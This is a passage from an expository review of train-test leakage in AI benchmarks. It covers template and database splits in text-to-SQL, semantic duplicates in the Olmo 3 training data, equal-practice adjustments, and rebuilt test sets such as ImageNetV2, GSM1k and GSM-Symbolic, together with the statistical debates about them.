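RATSQL's three scores probably don't come from successively harder versions of the same test. The database split would be a harder version of the template split only if the templates did not recur across databases, and they very probably do. Zhang and colleagues do not state this, but they wrote the templates before creating the extra databases, and they give 434 as the total. They also illustrate the new task with a single question, about the department in which a doctor works, that needs different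 queries on two similar databases. One database has a separate table for doctors, while the other lists them in a general table of people, so its query has to specify that the person is a doctor.

If the templates recur, the database split tests familiar questions on unfamiliar layouts, and the template split does the reverse. The drops from 89.0% to 43.4% and to 58.9% then reflect two different changes, so the 15.5-point difference between them does not measure any particular effect.

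The drop from 89.0% to 43.4% also doesn't isolate the loss from moving to a new database. The database split has far more training data, probably about 20,000 examples compared with 3,472. Its test databases also closely resemble those in training, because 19 of the 21 databases were derived from two originals and share many of their tables and columns. Both differences should make the test easier than one on an unrelated hospital's database. But an extra linking table makes queries longer, which would lower the score even for a system trained on that layout. The test also covers only about four databases, and the score depends on which ones are used, since RATSQL got 36.6% on the validation databases.

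In one example of what may go wrong, RATSQL left out a linking table that the schema changes had introduced. When Zhang and colleagues also trained RATSQL to predict which part of the query each word of the question would end up in, its test score rose from 43.4% to 47.2%. Layouts derived from familiar ones therefore still cause difficulty, though the size of the gap is unknown.

### How much to abstract away

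Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that pair each question with a logical form, an older notation for the meaning of questions, instead of an SQL query. They retrained a system designed for such data. This time the choice of split had little effect, which showed how much the definition of a template matters.

The questions "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" are paired with the same SQL query but different logical forms. In ATIS, the logical form contains an extra element if the question mentions flights explicitly, so a request for flights from Baltimore to San Francisco has a different logical form from a request for a reservation on the same route. Both datasets therefore have more distinct queries in their logical-form versions than in their SQL versions. A split by logical form can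 put one of these questions in the training set and its near-equivalent in the test set, so the effect may be small partly because the test was less new.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that logical forms follow the structure of the sentence more closely than SQL does and so may encourage a model to learn how to combine parts. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require grouping the logical forms by their corresponding SQL query and splitting the data by those groups.

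Somov and Tutubalina (2025) use a stricter definition in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*. They replace the names of tables and columns as well as the values, so queries with the same coarse pattern stay on the same side of the split, whatever they are about. They applied this definition to PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider, and kept the same databases in the training and test sets. They also used Spider's original split by database and a split by length, which puts short queries in the training set and long ones in the test set.

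The five systems scored between 67% and 86% on new templates, between 63% and 77% on new databases, and between 24% and 66% on longer queries. Even on one dataset, whether new templates or new databases were harder depended on the system. Three systems scored higher on new templates, and the other two, both versions of the language model Llama 3, scored higher on new databases.

These figures are not holdout gaps, because Somov and Tutubalina did not include a random split for comparison. The lack of one matters most for the length split, because long queries would probably be harder even for a system trained on queries of that length.

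### When the grouping misses the overlap

A group split can still leave complete overlap between the training and test sets if it groups by the wrong attribute. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by medical urgency. For the first version of the data, a program generated a million rows in four languages by adding various openings, times and closing remarks to 184 symptom phrases.

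Bayizere split these rows by phrase and, separately, by family. A file describing the family split listed no families or identical rows shared between the training and test sets. The same file listed 50 shared phrases, and all 114,321 test rows contained a phrase from the training data. The phrase determined the urgency label, so a model could have passed the test by memorizing each phrase's label. Bayizere had these numbers from the start but looked only at the zero counts for shared families and identical rows.

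This could not happen with task families as defined here, because a new family always has new templates. But one phrase could evidently belong to several of Bayizere's families. In the rebuilt corpus, which is only in Kinyarwanda, each phrase belongs to exactly one family. A tester should therefore check that no template appears under two family labels before treating a family split as stricter than a template split.

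Having two splits of the same data led to another error. The family split's test set is not a fair test of a model trained on the phrase split, because test rows in one split may be training rows in the other. In the first corpus, 89.2% of the family split's test rows appeared word for word in the phrase split's training data.

A problem that is harder to detect in the rebuilt corpus was that two phrasings of the same medical concept could fall into separate groups. Many concepts have one phrasing for a patient and another for somebody speaking on the patient's behalf, as in "I have a fever and a rash" and "my child has a fever and a rash". Bayizere at first grouped phrases only if one contained the other. According to the project's notes, this separated the two phrasings for 60 of 61 such concepts, although no surviving program reproduces the count. A looser comparison of wording would not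 have solved the problem. The two Kinyarwanda phrases for fever with a rash, for example, begin differently and have a word overlap of 0.40, below the 0.85 required by the project's test for near-duplicates. Bayizere solved the problem by grouping phrases using the authoring records, which list the phrases written for each concept. Outside testers who receive only the finished rows would have to judge meanings themselves.

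Bayizere produced *KinyaMed* alone, without a clinical collaborator, and does not present any of its model scores as evidence of quality. *KinyaMed* documents how completely the parts of a split can overlap even when the split looks clean, but not how much a model would gain from that overlap.

A split can also separate examples by a feature that makes no difference to the task. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to answer hospital staff's questions from patient records. The organisers split the questions by template rather than by patient, because the patient is just another value to fill in when a system writes a query. For example, "What is patient 100's gender?" and "Tell me patient 200's sex?" concern different patients, but their queries are the same apart from the number.

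### Known and new templates in one score

The competition's training data covered 100 templates. The test set contained questions from those 100 templates, questions from 34 new ones, and questions that the database could not answer, for which the correct response was to abstain. The organisers' overview reports a single score across all these questions at each level of penalty for wrong answers, so it does not separate results on known templates from results on new ones.

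Without a penalty, the winning team scored 88.17% on 1,167 questions, so it missed about 138. If the 934 answerable questions were spread evenly over the 134 templates, about 237 of them came from new templates. The team could have missed anywhere from none to 138 of those 237, so its score on new templates could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. Reporting separate scores for new and old templates would have made the competition a direct test of the template gap without any extra testing.

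The fourth-place team, from Korea University, generated additional training data partly from the question templates of the original EHRSQL dataset, which was also the source of the competition's templates. The organisers had withheld 34 templates from the training data, but this team's model may have been trained on some of them anyway.

### Data with less to share

Large drops are not universal. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports 29 experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets, where each row describes one case and the system predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The experiments measured how each type of leakage affects AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

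In one set of experiments, Roth compared random splits with splits by time. On the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the random split raised AUC by 0.023 on average. The effect was close to zero on datasets with no real change over time, which included 92 datasets of currency prices used as a control and 23 with columns that looked like dates but were not.

Some misuses of the test set had larger effects than this. Choosing the best of several models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) raised it by 0.045. Reusing the test set is probably the more urgent concern for a developer with an ordinary table of a few thousand rows. Fitting preprocessing steps, such as column rescaling, on the whole dataset instead of the training part changed AUC by 0.005 or less, although textbooks warn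 about it prominently.

The study provides much less evidence on group splits, because Roth tested them on only one dataset, a record of clicks on advertisements grouped by advertisement. One dataset cannot establish their general effect. Most of the corpus consists of rows that Roth treats as independent, and Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text, images or grouped data. A change of 0.023 in AUC also has no equivalent in points of exact match, so the effects of dates and templates cannot be compared by size.

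Datasets differ most in how much their test cases can share with training cases. Ten questions from one CSS template all have the same query apart from the values, so training on one of them supplies nearly the whole answer to the others. Two customers in a sales table may have nothing in common beyond the general pattern that the system is supposed to learn. The effect of shared content also depends on the system. When Roth copied 10% of the evaluation rows into the training data, decision trees, which can memorise single rows, gained more consistently than naive Bayes, a simple method that mostly averages. The average gain was 1.11 times its standard deviation across datasets for decision trees and 0.37 times for naive Bayes.

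### What a new split leaves unchanged

However researchers divide a dataset, both sides come from the same makers. As Bayizere writes, "Disjoint is not independent." The roughly 43 test templates in CSS are new to the system, but the same team wrote them and the other 391 for the same two databases. The EHRSQL templates originated in a poll of more than 200 staff at one university hospital in South Korea. A template split of either dataset estimates performance on further templates of that kind, not on the questions staff at another hospital might ask.

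Pretraining is a more serious limitation, because it can remove a gap without improving generalization. The neural networks that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested in 2018 learned their SQL from the training side of each split, so the templates held out for testing were new to them. A pretrained language model may have already seen those templates during pretraining.

The holdout gap then compares pretraining plus D₁ with pretraining plus D₀, the training set without relatives of the test cases. Suppose a model gets 90% right on templates with relatives anywhere in its training and 50% on templates without any. If the pretraining data contain no relatives of the test templates, a re-split shows the full gap of 40 points. If they contain relatives of half the test templates, the score under the template split rises to 70% and the measured gap shrinks to 20 points. If they contain relatives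 of all the test templates, the measured gap is zero, although the model is no better at handling new templates.

When the pretraining data are unknown, a small gap can therefore mean either that the model generalizes or that it had already seen the templates. A large gap is easier to interpret. RATSQL lost 30 points on CSS, so its pretraining did not make up for the missing templates, whatever the pretraining data contained.

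The highest score in Somov and Tutubalina's template test, 86%, came from a system based on GPT-4 and is hard to interpret. The system's developers did not fine-tune it. For each test question, it finds the five most similar questions on the training side and puts them in the prompt with their queries, so changing the split changes only which examples it can find. Spider had been public for years by then, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was composing new queries or had already seen these templates, or even these questions, in training. Masking more of the query does not help, because even the strictest definition of a template applies only to the data that the researchers can see. A test on material written after pretraining ended, such as new programming-contest problems, would rule out earlier exposure to the questions but not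 to their templates.

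## Training on relatives of the test items

Outsiders cannot remove relatives of the test items from a finished model's pretraining data, but they can train the model further on relatives of some test items and measure how its score changes on the items they left out. A random split of the benchmark would hide any gain on those items.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran this experiment on several benchmarks. They first searched a real training set to find out how common such relatives are.

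### Semantic duplicates in a public training set

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They used a 1% sample of the pretraining text and the full datasets from later stages of training, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model converted each training text and test item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. For each test item, the candidates were the 0.1% of training texts whose lists were most similar to the item's.

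Similar texts are often not duplicates, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked 100 candidates per test item from each training dataset, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it flagged. A pair counted as a semantic duplicate if the training text set the same task or a more general one, or supplied the insight that the test item requires. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a binary string. The matching task in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each zero counts as 1 and each one as −1.

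By this standard, every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched little of the pretraining text and because the judge missed 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate in a check against human labels. In the same check, however, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At an error rate of 5%, 100 non-duplicates would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time. The second judge presumably removed many of these false matches. The figures for only the single most similar text are safer, at about 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces, because they leave far fewer chances for a false match.

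### What decontamination misses

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, a step called decontamination. Most published methods compare strings. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for runs of 13 words that a training text shared with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the methods from several model releases, and some standard alternatives, to the duplicate pairs they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

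These rates may understate how well the methods work on raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered its datasets and the search could find only what was left. Still, no string comparison could detect many of the remaining pairs. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm.

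Filtering by embedding similarity with a strict cut-off deletes some harmless texts and misses the many duplicates below the cut-off. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, only 60–85% were duplicates. Training a small model on the judge's decisions is more promising. Two such classifiers found 84% and 89% of the duplicates in their validation data, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates according to the judge.

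Some developers now check whether training tasks overlap with test items in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Even a perfect check of this kind only rules out leaks of individual test items. The audit in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) checks a pool of 309 training tasks for leaked test items but explicitly treats related tasks as legitimate. A training set can pass such an audit even if it covers every task family in the benchmark.

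### Half of a benchmark in training

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of relatives by splitting each of three benchmarks randomly in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either the original items or semantic duplicates created for the study, and then tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. They also used a control benchmark from a related field to check whether any gain extended beyond the benchmark used for training.

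The clearest results came from 250 murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark. Its makers generated each story from a tree of facts about two suspects. The model has to name the murderer, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Spiesberger and colleagues made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing facts that do not affect the solution.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuning material | Trained half, % | Untouched half, % | Control, % |
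|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Original items | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Original items | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, four kinds | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
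| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Original items | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on half of MuSR raised the score on the other half from 66.0% to 87.3%. Each half has 125 stories, so these scores have standard errors of three or four points, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the gain. The model did no better on the stories it had trained on than on the others, which means it had learned how to solve this kind of mystery rather than the answers to particular ones.

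A developer who trained a model on half of MuSR and reported 87% on the other half would have followed the rules of a random split. That figure would be a fair estimate of the model's score on further MuSR mysteries. But a model that had never been trained on such mysteries scored 66%, and the random split would not reveal the difference.

Fine-tuning on similar texts is the fairest baseline for the family gap. Measured against it, the gap is 19 to 22 points, which rules out that any text on a similar subject would have helped as much. But part of the gain probably came from the quality of the worked solutions. In a shorter run, solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised the score to 82.5%, compared with 87.1% for those by Claude Opus 4.5.

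It is less clear whether the MuSR gain is shallow. The score on the control test, TrueDetective, stayed near 28%, but guessing gets about 24%. The test may be too hard for a model of this size, in which case the score would stay flat even if the model had become somewhat better at reasoning about evidence in general.

ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, gave a different result. Training on the original items raised the score on the untouched half by 6.5 points, but training on semantic duplicates did not raise it, and training on the most heavily altered duplicates lowered it by 8.5 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that swapping categories, shuffling clues and rewording the text together moved the puzzles too far from the originals. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test items were also in Olmo 3's training data word for word, so the model had already trained on many of the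 "untouched" puzzles before fine-tuning began. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised scores by 7.2 points on the untouched half of MBPP and by 11.7 points on the control, HumanEval, so the gain extended beyond MBPP. However, HumanEval also consists of short Python exercises, and many of its items probably belong to the same task families as MBPP's if families are defined by shared method. The control may therefore have been too similar to MBPP to show where the gain ended. The sampling error is also large, with a standard error of about five points for each gain if the scores before and after training are treated as independent.

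### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on relatives of a test exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from MBPP. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given item, 40% were duplicates of it according to the judge, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary training examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these examples with semantic duplicates of half the stories in MuSR, four for each story. In a third run, they replaced 500 with copies of the original stories.

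The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Untouched half: before fine-tuning | Untouched half: ordinary data only | Untouched half: with semantic duplicates | Untouched half: with original items | Trained half: with original items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 100.0 |

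Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the untouched half by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points compared with training on ordinary data. All three differences are statistically significant, though Olmo's is only narrowly so (p = 0.037).

Another reason Olmo's result is the weakest is that much of the final gap comes from the ordinary run getting worse. After five passes, the run with duplicates scored 56.5%, no better than the ordinary run's 57.4%. The run with duplicates then rose to 62.4%, while the ordinary run fell to 51.0%, close to guessing. Compared with the ordinary run's five-pass score, the gain is only 5 points. Neither Qwen model has this problem, since both ordinary runs finished above their starting scores.

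The last row separates two kinds of leakage. Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the stories whose originals it had trained on and 75.0% on the untouched half. A random split would reveal this 25-point advantage on memorised items, but not the further 11.7 points by which the untouched half exceeded the ordinary run, because those came from practice on the same family.

The number of duplicates in the training data is realistic only in some respects. Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so they used the rate for simple Python exercises, which are far more common on the internet than murder mysteries built from logic trees. They also gave every story its own four duplicates, so duplicates of one benchmark made up 5% of the training set. In natural data, one text can duplicate several easy exercises at once, so the overall share may be smaller.

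### Practice on the test task

A model can also benefit from preparation that includes no test items or duplicates of them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Examples include adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining data and choosing the mixture of data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard this, unlike contamination, as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they worry that some models have had more of it than others.

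They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models trained on more text generally score higher, so they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the level below which a model only guesses, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

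Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. On GSM8K, the extra training moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved by 21.

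The newer models' lead on MMLU depends on the question format, which is evidence that it doesn't come from memorised test questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Switching MMLU to the continuation format removed their lead there. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

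Multiple choice belongs to the environment under the swap rule, because it changes how the answer is presented but not which answer is correct. The GSM8K result is harder to classify. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples probably teaches some mathematics as well as a format, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that the models were equally good at mathematics before. The adjustment also works only if every model has had enough of this training that more would make little difference. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that this condition was met.

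Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised the average τ between pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

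The result depends on the practice material, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the same model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points with the choice of fine-tuning data. They instead train the model on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. They applied this procedure to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led the original by an average of 27 points, and most of that lead disappeared after the procedure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so the procedure does not make all models equal.

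Training on the test questions could have caused overfitting even without the answers. Wang and Heckel checked for this by adapting models to one half of a benchmark and testing them on the other. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which rules out substantial memorisation of particular questions. But both halves contain the same kinds of problem, as the halves of MuSR do, so the check cannot show whether the adapted models would do better on other mathematics.

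Equal practice can also test whether a low score reflects a real lack of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The filter might also have removed multiple-choice questions, and the models might then have scored lower on a biology test because the format was unfamiliar. To check, the developers fine-tuned the models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. This made little difference, and they concluded that the models probably didn't know the subject.

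### Bringing common tasks into training

One objection to this research is that developers have good reason to train on as many common tasks as they can. If people often ask for short Python functions, a model that has practised writing thousands of them is more useful, whether or not it could have written them without that practice. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this aim as valid, and accept that a model could be useful even if most of its generalization were shallow. They also warn against reading their results as proof that benchmark gains are illusory.

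Their reply concerns what developers claim from the score. The usual theory of held-out testing assumes that test and training material are separate, and they ask developers to disclose when they are not. Developers can fairly report that Olmo 3 scores 87% on MuSR mysteries after fine-tuning, but the score does not show that the model would reason equally well about evidence in an insurance dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise judge leakage by what developers claim from the score.

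Whether to adjust for practice depends on the same distinction. Someone who plans to use a model as it is should prefer the unadjusted score, because the model they use will have had that practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models directly for that purpose, and giving them equal practice first when choosing one to fine-tune.

The narrower claim matters more when more of a model's work falls outside the task families it was trained on. If nearly all of the work falls inside them, a score on familiar families is most of what a user needs. A random split doesn't measure what share of the work is familiar, and users can't work it out themselves if the training data is secret. Tests that hold out whole task families from training can at least measure how much performance drops on unfamiliar families, which newly written questions from familiar families cannot.

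## Rewriting and rebuilding test sets

New questions from familiar task families show only whether a published score depends on the particular questions in the test set. Researchers create them either by repeating the procedure that produced the original set or by filling known templates with new names and numbers.

### Following the original recipe

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, was the leading test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated its construction to make a new test set, ImageNetV2. They gathered new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and paid workers to confirm what each one showed. Systems scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. A similar rebuild of CIFAR-10,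 a set of tiny images in ten categories, lowered scores by 3 to 15 points. In both cases, the systems ranked in nearly the same order on the new test set as on the old one.

Repeated use of the old test set was an obvious possible explanation. Suppose 100 systems guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. All of them have a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 54% by luck. A developer who sees all 100 scores can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every system below 50% and then taking the majority vote of all 100 on each question. The vote will score about 60% on this test but only about 50% on any other.

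*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to slow this wear. An intermediary keeps the holdout set hidden and compares each submitted system's scores on the holdout and training data. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise, the developer sees the holdout score with a little random noise added. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing about the holdout cases, and the intermediary retires the set after a fixed number of disagreements. In a simulation with random labels, ordinary reuse of the holdout made a classifier appear over 60% accurate when its true accuracy was 50%, while the intermediary's estimates stayed near 50%. The method suits competitions better than public benchmarks, because anyone who can download the questions can bypass the intermediary.

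ImageNet showed little sign that developers had overfit its test set. Each point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, and each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. If developers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, their latest gains should have been smaller on the new images. Contamination was a minor concern, since most of these systems learned only from the benchmark's own training photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

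Small choices in selecting photographs had large effects on scores. Recht and colleagues measured how often workers agreed that a photograph showed its labelled category, and made three versions of the new test with different levels of agreement. Scores fell by about 12 points on average in the version meant to match the original test's level, fell by about 3 points in a version with higher agreement, and rose by about 2 points in the version with the highest. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a flaw in the matching. Only a few workers had judged each photograph, so some less clear photographs reached the required level by luck. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

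Researchers rebuilt GSM8K mainly out of concern about contamination, since language models learn from web text that may contain its questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K in the revised paper (13 in the first draft), while many of the strongest models dropped very little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation.

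The uneven losses also count against the idea that GSM1k is simply harder, since harder questions should lower every score. This argument is weaker for models near 100%, which might solve slightly harder school problems just as easily. Uneven losses can change rankings, because a model that loses 8 points may fall behind one that loses none.

### New numbers in old templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates that a program could fill in to make new questions. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a permitted range, and set conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answers whole numbers. They filled each template 50 times, producing 50 test sets that each contained one version of all 100 questions.

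Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reprint one of these templates. A cook peels a pieces of some food per minute and sautés b pieces in t minutes, and the question is how long she needs for n pieces. The answer is

n/a + (n/b) · t.

The template allows a from 4 to 15, b from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, t from 5 to 20, and n from 60 to 200 in steps of 10, provided that a and b both divide n.

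- Sophia peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes. For 90 shrimps, she peels for 90/6 = 15 minutes and cooks 90/30 = 3 batches for 30 minutes, so she needs 45 minutes.
- Claire peels 8 onions a minute and sautés 25 in 19 minutes. For 200 onions, she peels for 200/8 = 25 minutes and cooks 200/25 = 8 batches for 152 minutes, so she needs 177 minutes.

The method is the same, but 8 × 19 is harder than 3 × 10. These ranges allow 2,096 combinations of numbers, and GSM-Symbolic uses 50 fillings.

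Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, seven of which are in the table. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows the standard deviation that 100 independent questions of equal difficulty would produce.

| Model | Original 100 questions, % | Average of the 50 new sets, % | Standard deviation between sets | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
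| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted 21 of the 25 models whose score on the original questions was higher than the centre of their score distribution on the new sets. When only names changed, the original score was much closer to the centre, so changing the numbers accounted for most of the difference. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that the models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

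### Disputes over the statistics

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the spread between sets is unsurprising. Scores on 100 questions vary by chance, and every standard deviation in the table is smaller than chance would predict, probably because each set uses the same 100 templates and some are almost always easy for the model. The gap between the best and worst sets is also unsurprising, since with 50 random draws it averages about 4.5 standard deviations, or roughly 13 points for Gemma2-9B and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

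In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a true reasoner who can solve a question should solve every version of it, so even this much spread needs explaining. The two positions are compatible, because the spread is normal for a system that makes occasional slips. It shows that these models make such slips, but not whether the slips come from faulty reasoning or faulty arithmetic.

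The drop from the original questions is also uncertain, because each original score is based on only 100 answers. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21. Three did significantly worse on the new sets and one did significantly better. Two of these four results, for Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, are doubtful because a copying error seems likely. The published results give each of these models exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new sets as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' original scores differ by 17 points for Gemma-7B and 13 for Llama3-8B.

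The count of 21 models above the centre is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easy numbers, every model's original score will be higher. Ivanova and colleagues also compared two groups of seven less closely related models and found weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 and p = 0.078).

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and used a method that takes the shared templates into account. For each model they fitted

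log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. A negative β₁ means that new versions are harder for the model than originals from the same template. To judge the uncertainty, they refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on a random sample of whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant effect. That doesn't clear the other 12, because a score on 100 questions can easily be off by three points and a real drop of four or five could go undetected.

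The new questions also contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has 62 toys in the original question but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this template right 82.1% of the time with the new ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from one template. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

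Długosz and colleagues checked the whole dataset and confirmed the shift towards larger numbers. They then adjusted their equation for number size, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question (5.2 for Sophia's question and 5.9 for Claire's). Four of the eight significant effects then disappeared. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

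Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the arithmetic objection and checked the equations in Gemma2-9B-it's answers. They found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If an answer has four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the decline for some models, and memorised questions may explain part of the rest.

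### Newer models and irrelevant details

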